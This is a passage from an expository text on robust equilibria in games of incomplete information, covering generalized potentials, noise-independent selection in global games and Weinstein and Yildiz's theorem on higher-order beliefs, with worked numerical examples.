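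Allowing a mediator in the nearby games makes the test easier to pass than Kajii and Morris's. Without a mediator, nothing in the example would be robust, because the original game counts as one of its own nearby games and its Bayes Nash equilibria are very different from the outcome the mediator achieves. The robustness of that outcome therefore doesn't imply that the players will earn 1, since players with no correlating device still earn 1/2.

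### The main theorem

Ui showed that, in games with complete information, a unique maximiser of a potential function is robust. Morris and Ui proved a similar theorem for generalized potentials, in which the mediator may recommend a set of actions and let the player choose from it.

For each player, fix a collection of sets that together include all of that player's actions. A generalized potential F assigns a number to each state and combination of sets, one from each player's collection. Whatever player i believes about the state, the sets recommended to the others and the actions they choose from those sets, any set in i's collection that maximizes the expected value of F under that belief must contain one of i's best replies.

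Some belief-invariant rules for recommending sets maximise the expected value of F. By the theorem, the equilibria in which players choose from the sets recommended by such a rule form a non-empty robust set, meaning that every game close enough to the original has an equilibrium close to one of them. If there is only one such equilibrium, it is robust.

The theorem's strength depends on the sets. If each player has only one set, containing all their actions, every game has a generalized potential, and the robust set contains all belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria. Even then, the theorem implies that if a game has only one such equilibrium, that equilibrium is robust. If each set contains a single action, an ordinary potential, which may now depend on the state, is a generalized potential. The robust set then contains the belief-invariant rules that maximise the potential's expected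 value.

In the example, the common payoff is a potential, and its expected value cannot exceed 1. To reach 1, the players must always match in θ₁, so they must hear α with the same probability in that state. They must also always differ in θ₂, so their probabilities of hearing α in that state must add up to 1. Belief invariance requires each player's probability to be the same in both states, so both probabilities are 1/2. The mediator's coin toss is therefore the only maximiser, and it is robust.

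The proof is easiest to follow for an ordinary potential with a single maximiser σ\*, whose expected potential is V.

1. In a nearby game, call a type standard if it is certain of having its original payoff function. A fixed-point argument shows that there is an equilibrium in which the standard types' recommendations maximise the expected potential, given what the other types do, and the other types choose best replies. Standard types obey, because any profitable deviation would also raise the potential.
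2. The mediator could instead have given each standard type the recommendations that σ\* gives to the corresponding original type. This would have produced an expected potential close to V, because the other types are rare and the distribution of states and types is almost unchanged. The equilibrium must do at least as well.
3. Now describe the equilibrium in terms of the original types, by pooling all the new types that correspond to the same original one. As ε goes to zero, the pooled behaviour approaches a belief-invariant rule of the original game with an expected potential of at least V. Only σ\* achieves this, so the behaviour approaches σ\*.

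The first two steps follow Ui's argument for complete information. The pooling in the third step introduces correlation. In the example, all of player 1's groups correspond to a single original type, so pooling discards the information about which group contains n. The result looks like a mediator's coin toss. This is also why maximising the potential among Bayes Nash equilibria is not enough for robustness. Every Bayes Nash equilibrium of the example does that, with an expected potential of 1/2, and none is robust.

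### Is the example a coordination game?

In game theory, a coordination game is one in which an action becomes more attractive when others take it. This holds in θ₁, but the opposite holds in θ₂, and on average player 2's choice has no effect on whether player 1 should prefer α or β. Swapping the names of one player's actions doesn't make this a coordination game, since it turns θ₂ into a game of matching but θ₁ into a game of differing. The players do clearly have a coordination problem in the everyday sense. Ely and Pęski call the corresponding part of their own example a "common interest game".

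Morris and Ui show that in a supermodular game with a potential, the set of belief-invariant rules that maximise the expected potential always includes a Bayes Nash equilibrium. If only one Bayes Nash equilibrium maximises the expected potential, it is robust.

This is because a mediator adds nothing useful in such a game. We can replace the mediator in any belief-invariant rule with one who draws a single number u between 0 and 1 and recommends higher actions when u is higher, while keeping how often each type hears each recommendation the same. For example, if player 1's type originally heard "invest" 60% of the time and player 2's type heard it 30% of the time, the new mediator recommends investing to both if u is above 0.7, only to player 1 if u is between 0.4 and 0.7, and to neither if u is lower.

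This change never lowers the expected potential, because in a supermodular game the potential is on average at least as high when high actions are matched with high actions, whatever the state. For each fixed u, each player's action now depends only on their own type, so the players are following ordinary strategies. The expected potential averaged over u cannot exceed that of the best of these strategy combinations, so some combination of ordinary strategies does at least as well as the mediator. A combination that maximises the expected potential is a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

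In Morris and Ui's first example, the same change would make the players match in θ₂, which would reduce their payoff from 1 to 0.

### An investment game without dominance regions

Morris and Ui illustrate the supermodular result with a version of the investment game. Chance draws n from 0, 1, 2, … with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ, and the value of the investment is θ = rⁿ⁺¹, where r is between 0 and 1. As before, investing yields θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 otherwise. The players' information about n has the same form as in the first example. A player is "type k" if he or she knows that n is k − 1 or k, and "type 0" if he or she knows that n is 0. Player 1 has the even types and player 2 the odd ones.

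Since θ is strictly between 0 and 1, neither action is ever dominant. "Always invest" and "never invest" are both equilibria, as in a global game without extreme states.

Let p = 0.1 and r = 0.95. There is then exactly one other equilibrium in pure strategies, in which types 0 to 14 invest and types 15 and above stay out. Morris and Ui's formula for the cutoff is the smallest whole number τ for which

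r^τ < (1 − p)/(1 + r(1 − p)).

The right-hand side is 0.485, which lies between 0.95¹⁴ (0.488) and 0.95¹⁵ (0.463), so the cutoff is 15. The table shows the check for the two types on either side of the cutoff.

| | Expected θ | Probability that the other stays out | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 14 | 0.476 | 0.474 | 0.002 |
| Type 15 | 0.452 | 0.474 | −0.021 |

The game has a potential equal to θ if both players invest, 1 − θ if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both always invest, the expected potential is pr/(1 − r(1 − p)). If neither ever invests, it is 1 minus this amount. In the cutoff equilibrium, both players invest when n is at most 13, which contributes 0.582 to the expected potential, and neither invests when n is at least 15, which contributes 0.143.

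| Equilibrium | Expected potential |
|---|---|
| Always invest | 0.655 |
| Never invest | 0.345 |
| Types 0 to 14 invest | 0.725 |

Only the cutoff equilibrium maximises the expected potential, so it is robust. Both players invest when θ is 0.488 or more, and neither does when θ is 0.440 or less. The cutoff is slightly below the global game's cutoff of 1/2 because each player thinks the other is 53% likely to be the lower-numbered neighbouring type, who has more reason to invest. Van Damme and Carlsson needed dominance regions in the analyst's own game to get this kind of result, but here rare types in the nearby games can replace those regions.

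Suppose that not investing is dominant for types 50 and above. At least one player has such a type only 0.6% of the time. Type 49 thinks there is a 47% chance of facing type 50, and the expected value of θ is only 0.08, so type 49 stays out. Type 48 then stays out for the same reason, and so on down to type 15. The contagion stops at type 14, whose expected θ is just high enough to justify investing if type 13 invests. So "always invest" is no longer an equilibrium, and no equilibrium is close to it, because under "always invest" both players invest even when n is 14 or more, which happens 23% of the time. The result is the same if not investing is dominant only for types 100 and above, which appear only 0.003% of the time.

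The same method cannot remove "never invest" by starting from type 0, because type 0 occurs 10% of the time and making investing dominant for it would not be a rare change. But a nearby game can split each type into many by having each player also see a second number, independent of n. This number is drawn as in the elaboration that removed "both invest" in the previous section, except that investing is now dominant for a player whose second number is 0. Such players are very rare, and a player with any higher second number thinks it slightly more than 50% likely that the other player's is lower than their own.

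Suppose we already know that types 0 to 5 invest if their second number is below m, and consider the players who see m.

- Types 0 to 4 can only face types 0 to 5, so they expect the other player to invest with probability above 50%. Their expected θ is at least 0.79, so they invest.
- Type 5 faces type 4 with probability 53%, and more than half of that time type 4 has seen a lower number and invests. Even if type 6 never invests, the other player invests with probability above 26%. Type 5 needs an expected θ of at most 0.74 to invest, and has 0.76.

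By induction, types 0 to 5 invest regardless of their second number. Both players therefore invest whenever n is 4 or less, which happens 41% of the time, no matter how rare the players with a dominant action are. So "never invest" is not robust either. The second number carries no information about θ, and it changes the payoffs only for the rare players who see 0.

### Games without an exact potential

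For two-action supermodular games without an exact potential, Morris and Ui extend the monotone potentials of the previous section to incomplete information. Suppose a monotone potential, with the same positive weight for each player in all states, is highest in every state when everyone acts. Then "everyone always acts" is robust, whatever the players' information about the state.

They also generalise the critical path theorem. In the two-player investment game, suppose that θ is never below 0.6 and that a few types must not invest. If the probability that at least one player has such a type is ε, the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which both players invest with probability at least 1 − 3ε. The factor of 3 is the same as if θ were known to be 0.6, so uncertainty about θ above that level does not weaken the guarantee.

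Oyama and Takahashi proved that, with complete information and apart from ties, an equilibrium of such a game is robust only if it maximises a monotone potential. In the 2026 version of their paper, Morris and Ui leave open whether this is also true with incomplete information. If "everyone acts" is robust for every prior, it is robust when the state is known, so each state should have its own monotone potential. But the players' weights might differ from state to state, while the new theorem requires one set of weights for all states.

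## Games in which the kind of noise decides the outcome

In the two-player investment game, small errors in the players' signals leave only the risk-dominant equilibrium, whatever the distribution of the errors. Frankel and colleagues show that in supermodular games with any number of players and actions, a single strategy profile still survives elimination as the errors vanish, but which one survives can depend on their distribution.

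As in the investment game, payoffs vary continuously with the state, higher states make higher actions more attractive, and each player's lowest and highest actions have dominance regions. An outcome is noise-independent at a state if it arises there under every noise distribution.

### Why only one strategy profile survives

Elimination from above stops at the highest surviving strategy profile, and elimination from below stops at the lowest. Both are equilibria, and the proof has to show that they coincide. Frankel and colleagues begin with a simplified game with a flat prior and private values.

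Suppose that two players choose whether to invest, and that the two eliminations stopped at different cutoffs.

| | Player 1 invests above | Player 2 invests above |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surviving strategies | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Lowest surviving strategies | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Lowering both of the lowest strategies' cutoffs by 0.20, the larger of the two gaps, gives 0.40 and 0.35. Player 1's cutoff is then the same as under the highest strategies, and player 2 invests at least as often as under those strategies.

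With a flat prior, a player's belief about the difference between the two signals is the same at every signal. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to invest as often when player 1's signal is 0.60 and player 2's cutoff is 0.55 as when the signal is 0.40 and the cutoff is shifted to 0.35. So at 0.60 player 1 expects player 2 to invest at least as often as player 2 does under the highest strategies when player 1's signal is 0.40, and investing is also worth more in itself at 0.60. But both signals are cutoffs, so player 1 must be indifferent at each. This is a contradiction, so the gap is zero.

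With more actions, each strategy is a step function with several steps instead of one. The proof shifts the lowest strategies until they are at or above the highest ones everywhere, then makes the same comparison at a point where they touch.

The second part of the proof restores common values and a general prior. As in the two-player game, neither matters much when the noise is small, so the argument for the simplified game still holds approximately. The approximation becomes exact as the noise goes to zero. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, note that the original game may have several equilibria while the noise is positive, but these all converge to the equilibrium of the simplified game.

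The proof shows that the two sets of cutoffs coincide, but not where they lie.

### Three players in a ring

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2023), in *Global Game Selections in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, discuss a three-player example in which each player cares more about one neighbour than the other. Investing costs c and brings a bonus that depends on who else invests. The bonuses are general numbers in the paper, and the table sets them to 1, 4 and 5.

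| Who else invests | Bonus from investing |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the right-hand neighbour | 1 |
| Only the left-hand neighbour | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

If the cost of investing, c, is known and lies between 0 and 5, "everyone invests" and "nobody invests" are both equilibria. If c is instead the unknown state, with a flat prior, and each player sees it with a small error that averages zero, players invest when their signals of c are low enough.

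Player 1 sits to the left of player 2, player 2 to the left of player 3, and player 3 to the left of player 1. Under each of two noise distributions, the players' signals fall in one of three equally likely orders. The player who comes first might have an error of −0.01, the second 0 and the third 0.01, each with a little extra randomness to make the errors continuous.

| Possible orders, lowest cost signal first | Expected bonus at the cutoff | Outcome if c is 2.5 |
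|---|---|---|
| 1–2–3, 2–3–1, 3–1–2 | (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3 | Everyone invests |
| 1–3–2, 3–2–1, 2–1–3 | (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 | Nobody invests |

A player whose signal is at the cutoff expects those with lower signals to invest, but does not know where his or her signal ranks. The player with the lowest signal gets no bonus, and the player with the highest gets 5. The bonus for the player with the second-lowest signal is 4 if the player with the lowest signal is on the left, as in the first row, and 1 if that player is on the right, as in the second. Players therefore invest at costs below 3 under the first row's distribution and below 2 under the second's, however small the errors are.

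With the paper's bonuses b₀ < b₁ < b₂, the noise distribution determines whether everyone or nobody invests when c is between (b₀ + b₂)/3 and (b₁ + b₂)/3. Below this range everyone invests under every noise distribution, and above it nobody invests under any.

The errors in this example are correlated across players. Van Damme and Carlsson allowed this, but Frankel and colleagues assumed independent errors. Independent errors can also change the outcome. Suppose that each player's error, in thousandths, is equally likely to be any of three numbers (again with a little extra randomness):

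- Player 1: −4, 1 or 3
- Player 2: −3, −1 or 4
- Player 3: −2, 0 or 2

Each player's error then has a 5/9 chance of being larger than the left-hand neighbour's, as with a set of dice in which each die usually beats the next. A player at the cutoff assigns probability 5/9 to the left-hand neighbour investing and 4/9 to the right-hand neighbour investing. The expected bonus, and so the cutoff, is 2.67. Reversing the signs of all the errors swaps these probabilities and lowers the cutoff to 2.33, so the outcome at a cost of 2.5 again depends on the noise. If the errors are independent and identically distributed, both probabilities are 1/2 and the cutoff is 2.5, whatever the distribution.

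### Why two players with two actions are different

In a two-player game, the probabilities that the players at their cutoffs assign to each other investing sum to 1 under any noise distribution. In the three-player ring, the probabilities that the players assign to their left-hand neighbours investing sum to 2 under one noise distribution and to 1 under the other.

In the earlier asymmetric investment game, a different error distribution would not change the value of θ at which the players' required levels of confidence sum to 1, but it would change the tiny distance between their cutoffs.

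Basteck and colleagues extend this reasoning to two-player games in which only one player is limited to two actions. Suppose a government decides whether to build a road while a firm chooses among several sizes of plant. The government has one cutoff, and the firm has one for each increase in size. When the government's signal is at its cutoff, the government assigns some probability to the firm's signal being below each of the firm's cutoffs. When the firm's signal is at one of those cutoffs, the firm assigns the same probability to the government's signal being above the government's cutoff. One list of probabilities therefore describes what both players expect. If the noise changes, moving the firm's cutoffs closer to the government's or further away can restore that list, so the same choices remain best replies.

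If both players have three actions, each has two cutoffs. Adjusting the three distances between neighbouring cutoffs is then generally not enough to restore all four probabilities.

Basteck and colleagues list the supermodular games in which the numbers of players and actions are enough to determine whether the kind of noise decides the outcome. In their list, "identical" players have the same payoffs and care only about how many of the others choose each action. The players in the ring are not identical in this sense, because they care which neighbour invests.

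| Supermodular game | Is the outcome always noise-independent? |
|---|---|
| Two players, at least one with only two actions | Yes |
| Any number of identical players with two actions | Yes |
| Two identical players with three actions | Yes |
| Two identical players with four actions | No |
| Three identical players with three actions | No |
| Two different players with three actions each | No |
| Three or more different players with two actions | No |

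For players with identical payoffs and two actions, the uniform rule gives the correct cutoff even when the players' beliefs are not uniform. In a three-player example, investing pays θ if both of the other players invest, θ − 0.8 if one does and θ − 1 if neither does. The rule gives a cutoff of (0 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.6. If players 1 and 2 have far more precise signals than player 3, then at the cutoff player 3 assigns a 40% chance to both others investing and a 60% chance to neither investing. Players 1 and 2 each assign a 30% chance to both others investing, 50% to one and 20% to neither. None of these beliefs is uniform, but each makes the player who holds it indifferent at 0.6.

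### Potentials and smaller games

When counting does not settle whether an outcome is noise-independent, a potential may. Frankel and colleagues prove that an outcome is noise-independent if it maximises a local potential and each player's payoff is concave in their own action. For two-action supermodular games, Morris and colleagues show that an outcome is noise-independent if and only if it maximises a strict monotone potential. In the ring, such a potential exists for "everyone invests" at costs below 2 and for "nobody invests" at costs above 3, but for neither outcome between 2 and 3.

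Basteck and colleagues offer a simpler method for games with many actions. They divide the game into smaller ones by listing some action profiles from lowest to highest and considering the smaller game between each neighbouring pair. If noise selects the upper profile in every smaller game below some profile a, and the lower profile in every smaller game above a, then it selects a in the whole game. If the choice in each smaller game is noise-independent, so is the choice of a.

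They apply the method to three lenders who decide whether to refinance a firm. Each can refuse, make a secured loan or make an unsecured one.

| | Both others refuse | One other refuses, or both lend with security | Both others lend, at least one without security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Secured loan | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| Unsecured loan | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |

If secured loans are not available, an unsecured loan is worth (0 + 0.67 + 2)/3 = 0.89 under the uniform rule, so everyone refuses. With secured loans, the game divides into two smaller games with two actions each. In the choice between refusing and lending with security, a secured loan is worth (0.67 + 1.33 + 1.33)/3 = 1.11, which is better than refusing. In the choice between the two kinds of loan, a secured one is worth 1.44 and an unsecured one 1.56. All three therefore lend without security, under any noise distribution.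 Although nobody makes a secured loan, the option changes the outcome by making an unsecured loan less risky.

Another of their examples is a team whose output depends on its least productive member. For each possible increase in effort, the method divides each member's extra cost by the extra benefit that member would get if everyone made the increase. Noise selects the increase if these ratios sum to less than 1. If each ratio is 0.2, a team of four makes the increase but a team of six does not. If the sum crosses 1 only once as effort rises, the method gives a level of effort for the whole game that does not depend on the kind of noise.

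### The link with robustness

It is almost true that an equilibrium that survives all rare payoff changes also survives every kind of small noise. It is not exactly true because a global game is not itself an elaboration.

Basteck and colleagues bridge this gap with a game that has simpler payoffs. Chance draws a number uniformly from a long interval, and each player sees it with an error of the given kind. The lowest action is dominant for players who see a number below 0, and all other players have the original payoffs. They prove that, for numbers far enough above 0, the highest equilibrium of this game prescribes the actions that players in the global game take at states just above the one of interest. A mirror-image game, in which the highest action is dominant above 0, gives the actions just below that state.

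If the range is long enough, dominant actions are rare and both games are elaborations, so a robust equilibrium must lie between the two outcomes. When a noise distribution selects the same outcome just above and just below the state, the robust equilibrium must be that outcome.

The condition matters in games with ties, such as the earlier one in which all payoffs are 0 and every combination of independent choices is robust. Suppose investing pays θ whatever the others do, so this game occurs at θ = 0. Everyone then invests when θ is just above 0 and nobody invests when θ is just below 0, so the global game selects no single outcome at 0. Basteck and colleagues avoid this problem by considering equilibria that are also robust in all games with nearby payoffs. Every noise distribution selects such an equilibrium.

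The ring has no robust equilibrium at a cost of 2.5, because one noise distribution selects "everyone invests" and the other selects "nobody invests." More generally, a game has no robust equilibrium if two noise distributions each select a single outcome and those outcomes differ.

Conversely, if an equilibrium of a two-action supermodular game without ties is not robust, noise in which the players' errors are ranked, as in the ring, selects something else. *Supplement to “Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games”* (Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) derives this ranking from an order in which an action can spread among the players.

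With three actions, the converse fails. *Noise-independent selection in global games and monotone potential maximizer* (Honda, 2011) gives a game with two identical players and three actions in which no equilibrium maximises a monotone potential. *Every symmetric 3×3 global game of strategic complementarities has noise-independent selection* (Basteck and Daniëls, 2011) proves that the outcome of every supermodular game of this size is nevertheless noise-independent. In a note from the same year, Oyama and Takahashi show that such a game may have no robust equilibrium. They attribute the difference to the assumption that errors in a global game are independent of the state. Elaborations do not have this restriction, so they can rule out equilibria that are selected under every kind of global-game noise.

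### What an analyst can still predict

Basteck and colleagues prove that when the noise is small, the outcome at a given state depends only on the payoffs at that state and the noise distribution, not on the prior or on which economic variable is treated as uncertain. According to Oury (2013), in *Noise-independent selection in multidimensional global games*, the number of uncertain variables does not matter either if the outcome is noise-independent.

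In the ring, both outcomes are equilibria at every cost between 0 and 5 when the cost is common knowledge. When the noise is small, an analyst who doesn't know its distribution can predict that the players will invest at costs below 2 and won't invest at costs above 3, but can't predict which outcome will occur between 2 and 3. Even in that range, all three players will almost certainly make the same choice, and a lower cost will never stop them from investing if the noise distribution stays the same.

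To narrow the range further, the analyst needs to know how the players' errors compare with one another, not how large they are. In the ring, knowing that the errors are independent and have the same distribution would be enough. That assumption is harder to defend when some players are much better informed than others. The counterexamples that Basteck and colleagues cite include a model of currency attacks with one large speculator and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how precise the large speculator's information is relative to everyone else's.

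## Changing only very high-order beliefs

The previous tests draw the state and the players' types from a prior, and the analyst asks what happens in most draws. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) starts instead from the beliefs players hold when they choose. An analyst may learn what a player believes about θ, what the player thinks the other believes about θ, and perhaps a few orders more, but can never learn the whole infinite list. The paper therefore assumes the analyst knows the beliefs almost exactly up to some high order and knows nothing about the orders beyond it.

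No selection among several strict equilibria survives this test. In the investment game at θ = 0.4, the test rules out "neither invests" as well as "both invest", even though "neither invests" survives both small independent noise and rare payoff changes.

### What counts as close

Let dᵏ be the distance between two types' beliefs at order k. In the sense Weinstein and Yildiz use, a sequence of types approaches a given type if dᵏ goes to zero for each k taken separately. This is convergence in the product topology. Orders can converge at different speeds, so at every point in the sequence, beliefs at very high orders may still be completely different from the given type's. For example, a sequence approaches common knowledge of θ = 0.4 if, for every n, its nth type agrees with common knowledge through the first n orders.

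A global game also approaches the game with a known θ in this sense. As the errors shrink, the beliefs of a player who sees 0.4 converge at every order to common knowledge that θ is 0.4.

The theorem also needs a richness condition, that every action of every player is strictly dominant in some possible state. The investment game meets this condition if θ can take values below 0 and values above 1. Rubinstein's email game does not, because B is never dominant.

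### Two chains of types

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate the theorem with the investment game at θ = 0.4. In their first chain, θ is −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. If θ is 0.4, the players' computers exchange messages as in the email game, but each message is lost with probability 1/2. Type k is a player whose computer has sent and received a total of k messages. Each type k ≥ 1 assigns probability 2/3 to facing type k − 1, and type 0 assigns probability 2/3 to facing the player 1 who knows that θ is −0.4. The second chain is the same except that 1.2 replaces −0.4.

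| | Chain that starts at θ = −0.4 | Chain that starts at θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 who knows that θ is not 0.4 | Stays out (dominant) | Invests (dominant) |
| Type 0's expected θ | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Type 0's gain from investing | At most −0.80 | At least 0.60 |
| Gain from investing for types 1, 2, 3, … | At most −0.27 | At least 0.07 |

Contagion makes everyone in the first chain stay out and everyone in the second invest. Type 100 in either chain knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through 100 orders. An analyst who checked all 100 orders could not tell which chain the player belonged to, or whether θ was common knowledge.

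Public signals can have the same effect. In another of their examples, based on work by Morris and Shin, private signals have normal errors with standard deviation ε, and θ has a normal prior with mean y and variance ε/√(2π), so the prior becomes more concentrated as the errors shrink. For tiny ε, the cutoff is about 0.18 if y is 0.7 and about 0.82 if y is 0.3. A player who sees 0.4 therefore invests if y is 0.7 but stays out if y is 0.3, even though in both cases the player's beliefs at each order approach common knowledge that θ is 0.4.

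### The theorem and its proof

An action is rationalizable for a type if it survives iterated elimination. Under the richness condition, if an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many states and types, then for every k there is another type whose first k orders of belief are almost the same and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for investing at θ = 0.4.

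1. A player who is certain that θ is 1.2 invests.
2. A player who is certain that θ is 0.4, and that the other player is of the kind in step 1, expects company and invests. This player's first-order belief is the same as under common knowledge of θ = 0.4.
3. A player who is certain that θ is 0.4, and that the other player is of the kind in step 2, also invests. Now the first two orders are the same.

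Each further step adds one order of agreement. In a general game, an action survives elimination because it is a best reply to some belief about the state and the others' surviving actions. The proof replaces each of the others' actions in that belief with a type for whom only that action survives, without changing the player's belief about the state. If the player's own action is only tied for best, the proof first adds a tiny probability of a state in which it is dominant.

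The players in steps 2 and 3 are certain that the other player is wrong about something, which cannot happen under a common prior. But Lipman proved in 2003 that types from finite models with a common prior can come arbitrarily close to any type, order by order. A unique rationalizable action stays unique under small enough changes of this kind, so the theorem still holds if the analyst considers only models with a common prior.

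Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that types with a single rationalizable action are typical, because they exist arbitrarily close to any type and small changes do not affect what they do. They also conclude that a finite type with several rationalizable actions lies on the border between regions, one for each of those actions, where that action is the only rationalizable one. An analyst who learned more might therefore discover a unique outcome, but cannot know in advance which one.

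The other conclusion is that a prediction is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy. Refining equilibrium, whether by risk dominance or efficiency, therefore adds no robust predictions. At θ = 0.4, the analyst cannot predict that the players will make the same choice. Player 1 might be type 101 in the investing chain while player 2 is type 100 in the other chain. Each is then confident enough that the other will make the same choice, but they choose differently. The analyst can predict less here than in the three-player ring, where all three players almost certainly make the same choice under any kind of small noise.

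### Why the investing chain needs an unusual prior

Both chains have a common prior, but it gives θ = 0.4 a probability of only 1/2, whereas Kajii and Morris's test requires one close to 1. The staying-out chain can be adjusted to meet this requirement, as the elaboration that removed "both invest" showed.

A common prior under which payoff changes are rare cannot produce the investing chain. Investing at θ = 0.4 takes 60% confidence, so each situation can be at most two thirds as likely as the one before, as in the critical path theorem. Type 0 still thinks θ may be 1.2 and needs less confidence, so the first situation with θ = 0.4 can be up to twice as likely as θ = 1.2. All the situations with θ = 0.4 together are then at most 2 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 6 times as likely as θ = 1.2. The state that starts the chain, θ = 1.2, must therefore have a probability of at least 1/7.

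The types that matter for the theorem are also rare under the chain's prior. Both players are of type 20 or above only about once in two million draws. Whether this is a good reason to ignore them depends on what the prior represents. If chance draws the types, Weinstein and Yildiz agree that the analyst can use the prior to make sharper predictions. For example, suppose the analyst assigns a probability of 90% to common knowledge of θ = 0.4 and 5% to each chain, then learns that player 2 knows θ through at least ten orders. The probability of common knowledge rises to about 99.99%.

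But Weinstein and Yildiz think that in many situations nothing was ever drawn from a prior. The players have beliefs, and the prior is a way of writing them down. An analyst who does not know the whole list of beliefs therefore cannot say what probability the prior gives the usual payoffs.

### Players with different priors

Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem holds whether or not the players share a prior, but a common prior matters a great deal if the analyst returns to asking what happens most of the time. *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors* (Oyama and Tercieux, 2009) lets each player in a nearby game have their own prior. Each prior must assign probability at least 1 − ε to the event that the players know the original payoffs, know that they all know them, and so on up to order N. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for some N, every such nearby game with small enough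 ε has an equilibrium in which behaviour is almost the same according to each player's prior.

A generic game has a robust equilibrium only if it has a single rationalizable outcome, which is then the robust equilibrium. "Generic" here excludes games in which some actions survive elimination only because of ties.

A version of their construction shows how "both invest" can spread at θ = 0.4. Each player has a number, and the two numbers always differ by one. Each player's prior assigns probability 1 to the other having the lower number, which is k with probability 0.0001 × 0.9999ᵏ. Investing is dominant for a player with number 0, and everyone else has the original payoffs. A player with number 1 is sure that the other has 0 and will invest, and so invests too. The same reasoning then applies to number 2 and every higher number, so everyone invests. Yet both priors assign a 99% probability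 to the players knowing the original payoffs through 99 orders. If staying out is dominant at number 0 instead, everyone stays out. Under a common prior, the probabilities that player 1 has the higher number and that player 2 does must sum to 1, so they could not both be 1 as they are here.

A weaker guarantee still holds when the players' priors differ only slightly. Suppose that no state is more than r times as likely under one player's prior as under the other's. Oyama and Tercieux extend the critical path theorem to this case. For two players with the same threshold p, the extended theorem gives a guarantee if p is below 1/(1 + r). "Neither invests" has thresholds of 0.4, so the guarantee requires r to be below 1.5. At r = 1.2, there is an equilibrium in which the probability that neither player invests is at least 1 − 5ε under either prior, compared with 1 − 3ε under a common prior.

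The result applies beyond coordination games. Two-player matching pennies has a robust equilibrium under a common prior, but not when the players' priors can differ. Player 1 can then expect the coins to match more often than not while player 2 expects the opposite, and each can be choosing their only rationalizable action.

When a generic game has several rationalizable outcomes, an analyst who predicts behaviour using their own prior must allow for every probability distribution over those outcomes. In the investment game at θ = 0.4, these distributions include ones in which exactly one player usually invests.

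### How much uncertainty about payoffs is reasonable

The richness condition rules out any common knowledge about payoffs that would prevent an action from being dominant. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta argues that this condition is often unnecessarily demanding, and generalises the theorem to cases where some restrictions on payoffs are common knowledge.

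Such restrictions can change which actions are rationalizable. If it were common knowledge that θ never exceeds 1, staying out would always be a best response to the other player staying out. Staying out would then be rationalizable for every type, so no chain could make investing the only rationalizable action. This assumption may be right for a bank run, where leaving money in the bank may never be dominant.

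However, the restriction has to be common knowledge; it is not enough for every player to believe it. *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) lets players disagree about which payoffs are possible. Richness can then hold only at a high order, for example when player 1 thinks that player 2 thinks that player 1 considers every action potentially dominant. This weaker condition, richness at some order, typically holds, so an analyst who is sure that θ cannot exceed 1 would also have to be sure that the players agree on this at every order.

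Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem applies to games in which each player moves once. They could extend it to dynamic games only by assuming that players sometimes make moves they did not intend. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a similar theorem in dynamic games.

### Closeness at all orders at once

A more basic objection, familiar from the email game, is that agreement on finitely many orders of belief leaves out the higher-order beliefs that cause the contagion. For example, type 100 in the staying-out chain is only one-third sure at order 101.

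Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, define closeness by behaviour instead. For each type, game and action, they find the smallest loss that players must tolerate for the action to survive elimination. Two types are close if this loss is nearly the same for both, for every action in every game. In the staying-out chain, investing survives for types 1, 100 and 1,000 only if players tolerate a loss of 0.27. Under common knowledge, it survives without any loss. The chain's types therefore do not approach common knowledge in this stricter sense.

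They also prove that if a sequence of types approaches a limit order by order, the tolerated loss cannot jump up at the limit, so an action that nearby types can justify remains justifiable there. The loss can still jump down, as the chain shows, so new actions can become justifiable at the limit.

With the stricter notion, having several rationalizable actions is no longer a borderline case. At θ = 0.4, both equilibria are strict, so both actions remain rationalizable for every type close enough to common knowledge. The common prior also matters again, because types from finite models can still approximate every type, but not if the models must have a common prior.

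Dekel and colleagues do not say what their notion requires of beliefs, but *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010) gives a sufficient condition. The least upper bound of the distances d¹, d², d³ and so on must go to zero, so beliefs must become similar at every order at the same rate. If θ is common knowledge in the limit, the condition requires θ to be common p-belief with p approaching 1. In both of Weinstein and Yildiz's chains, θ = 0.4 is never common p-belief for any p above 1/3, which is too low to protect either equilibrium.

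The condition is also necessary when the limit is a type from a finite model. If a sequence of types fails the condition, Chen and colleagues can construct a game in which an action is strictly rationalizable at the limit but is not rationalizable for infinitely many types in the sequence. The condition is not always necessary for limits that require infinitely many types.

These results restore continuity, but they do not refute Weinstein and Yildiz, who point out that nobody can confirm common p-belief by checking finitely many orders of belief. An analyst can sometimes establish it from how the players got their information, for example if both were in the room when someone announced θ and each saw the other listening. But Weinstein and Yildiz's analyst knows only some of the players' beliefs, not how they got their information. Their theorem is a strong argument against inferring common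 knowledge from many levels of mutual knowledge, and a much weaker one against predictions for players who have all heard the same public announcement.

### Players who stop reasoning

One reason Weinstein and Yildiz give for ignoring distant orders is that players probably have only partly formed beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem, in which players act on beliefs of every order, because a player who has no belief at order 101 can't change behaviour in response to it.

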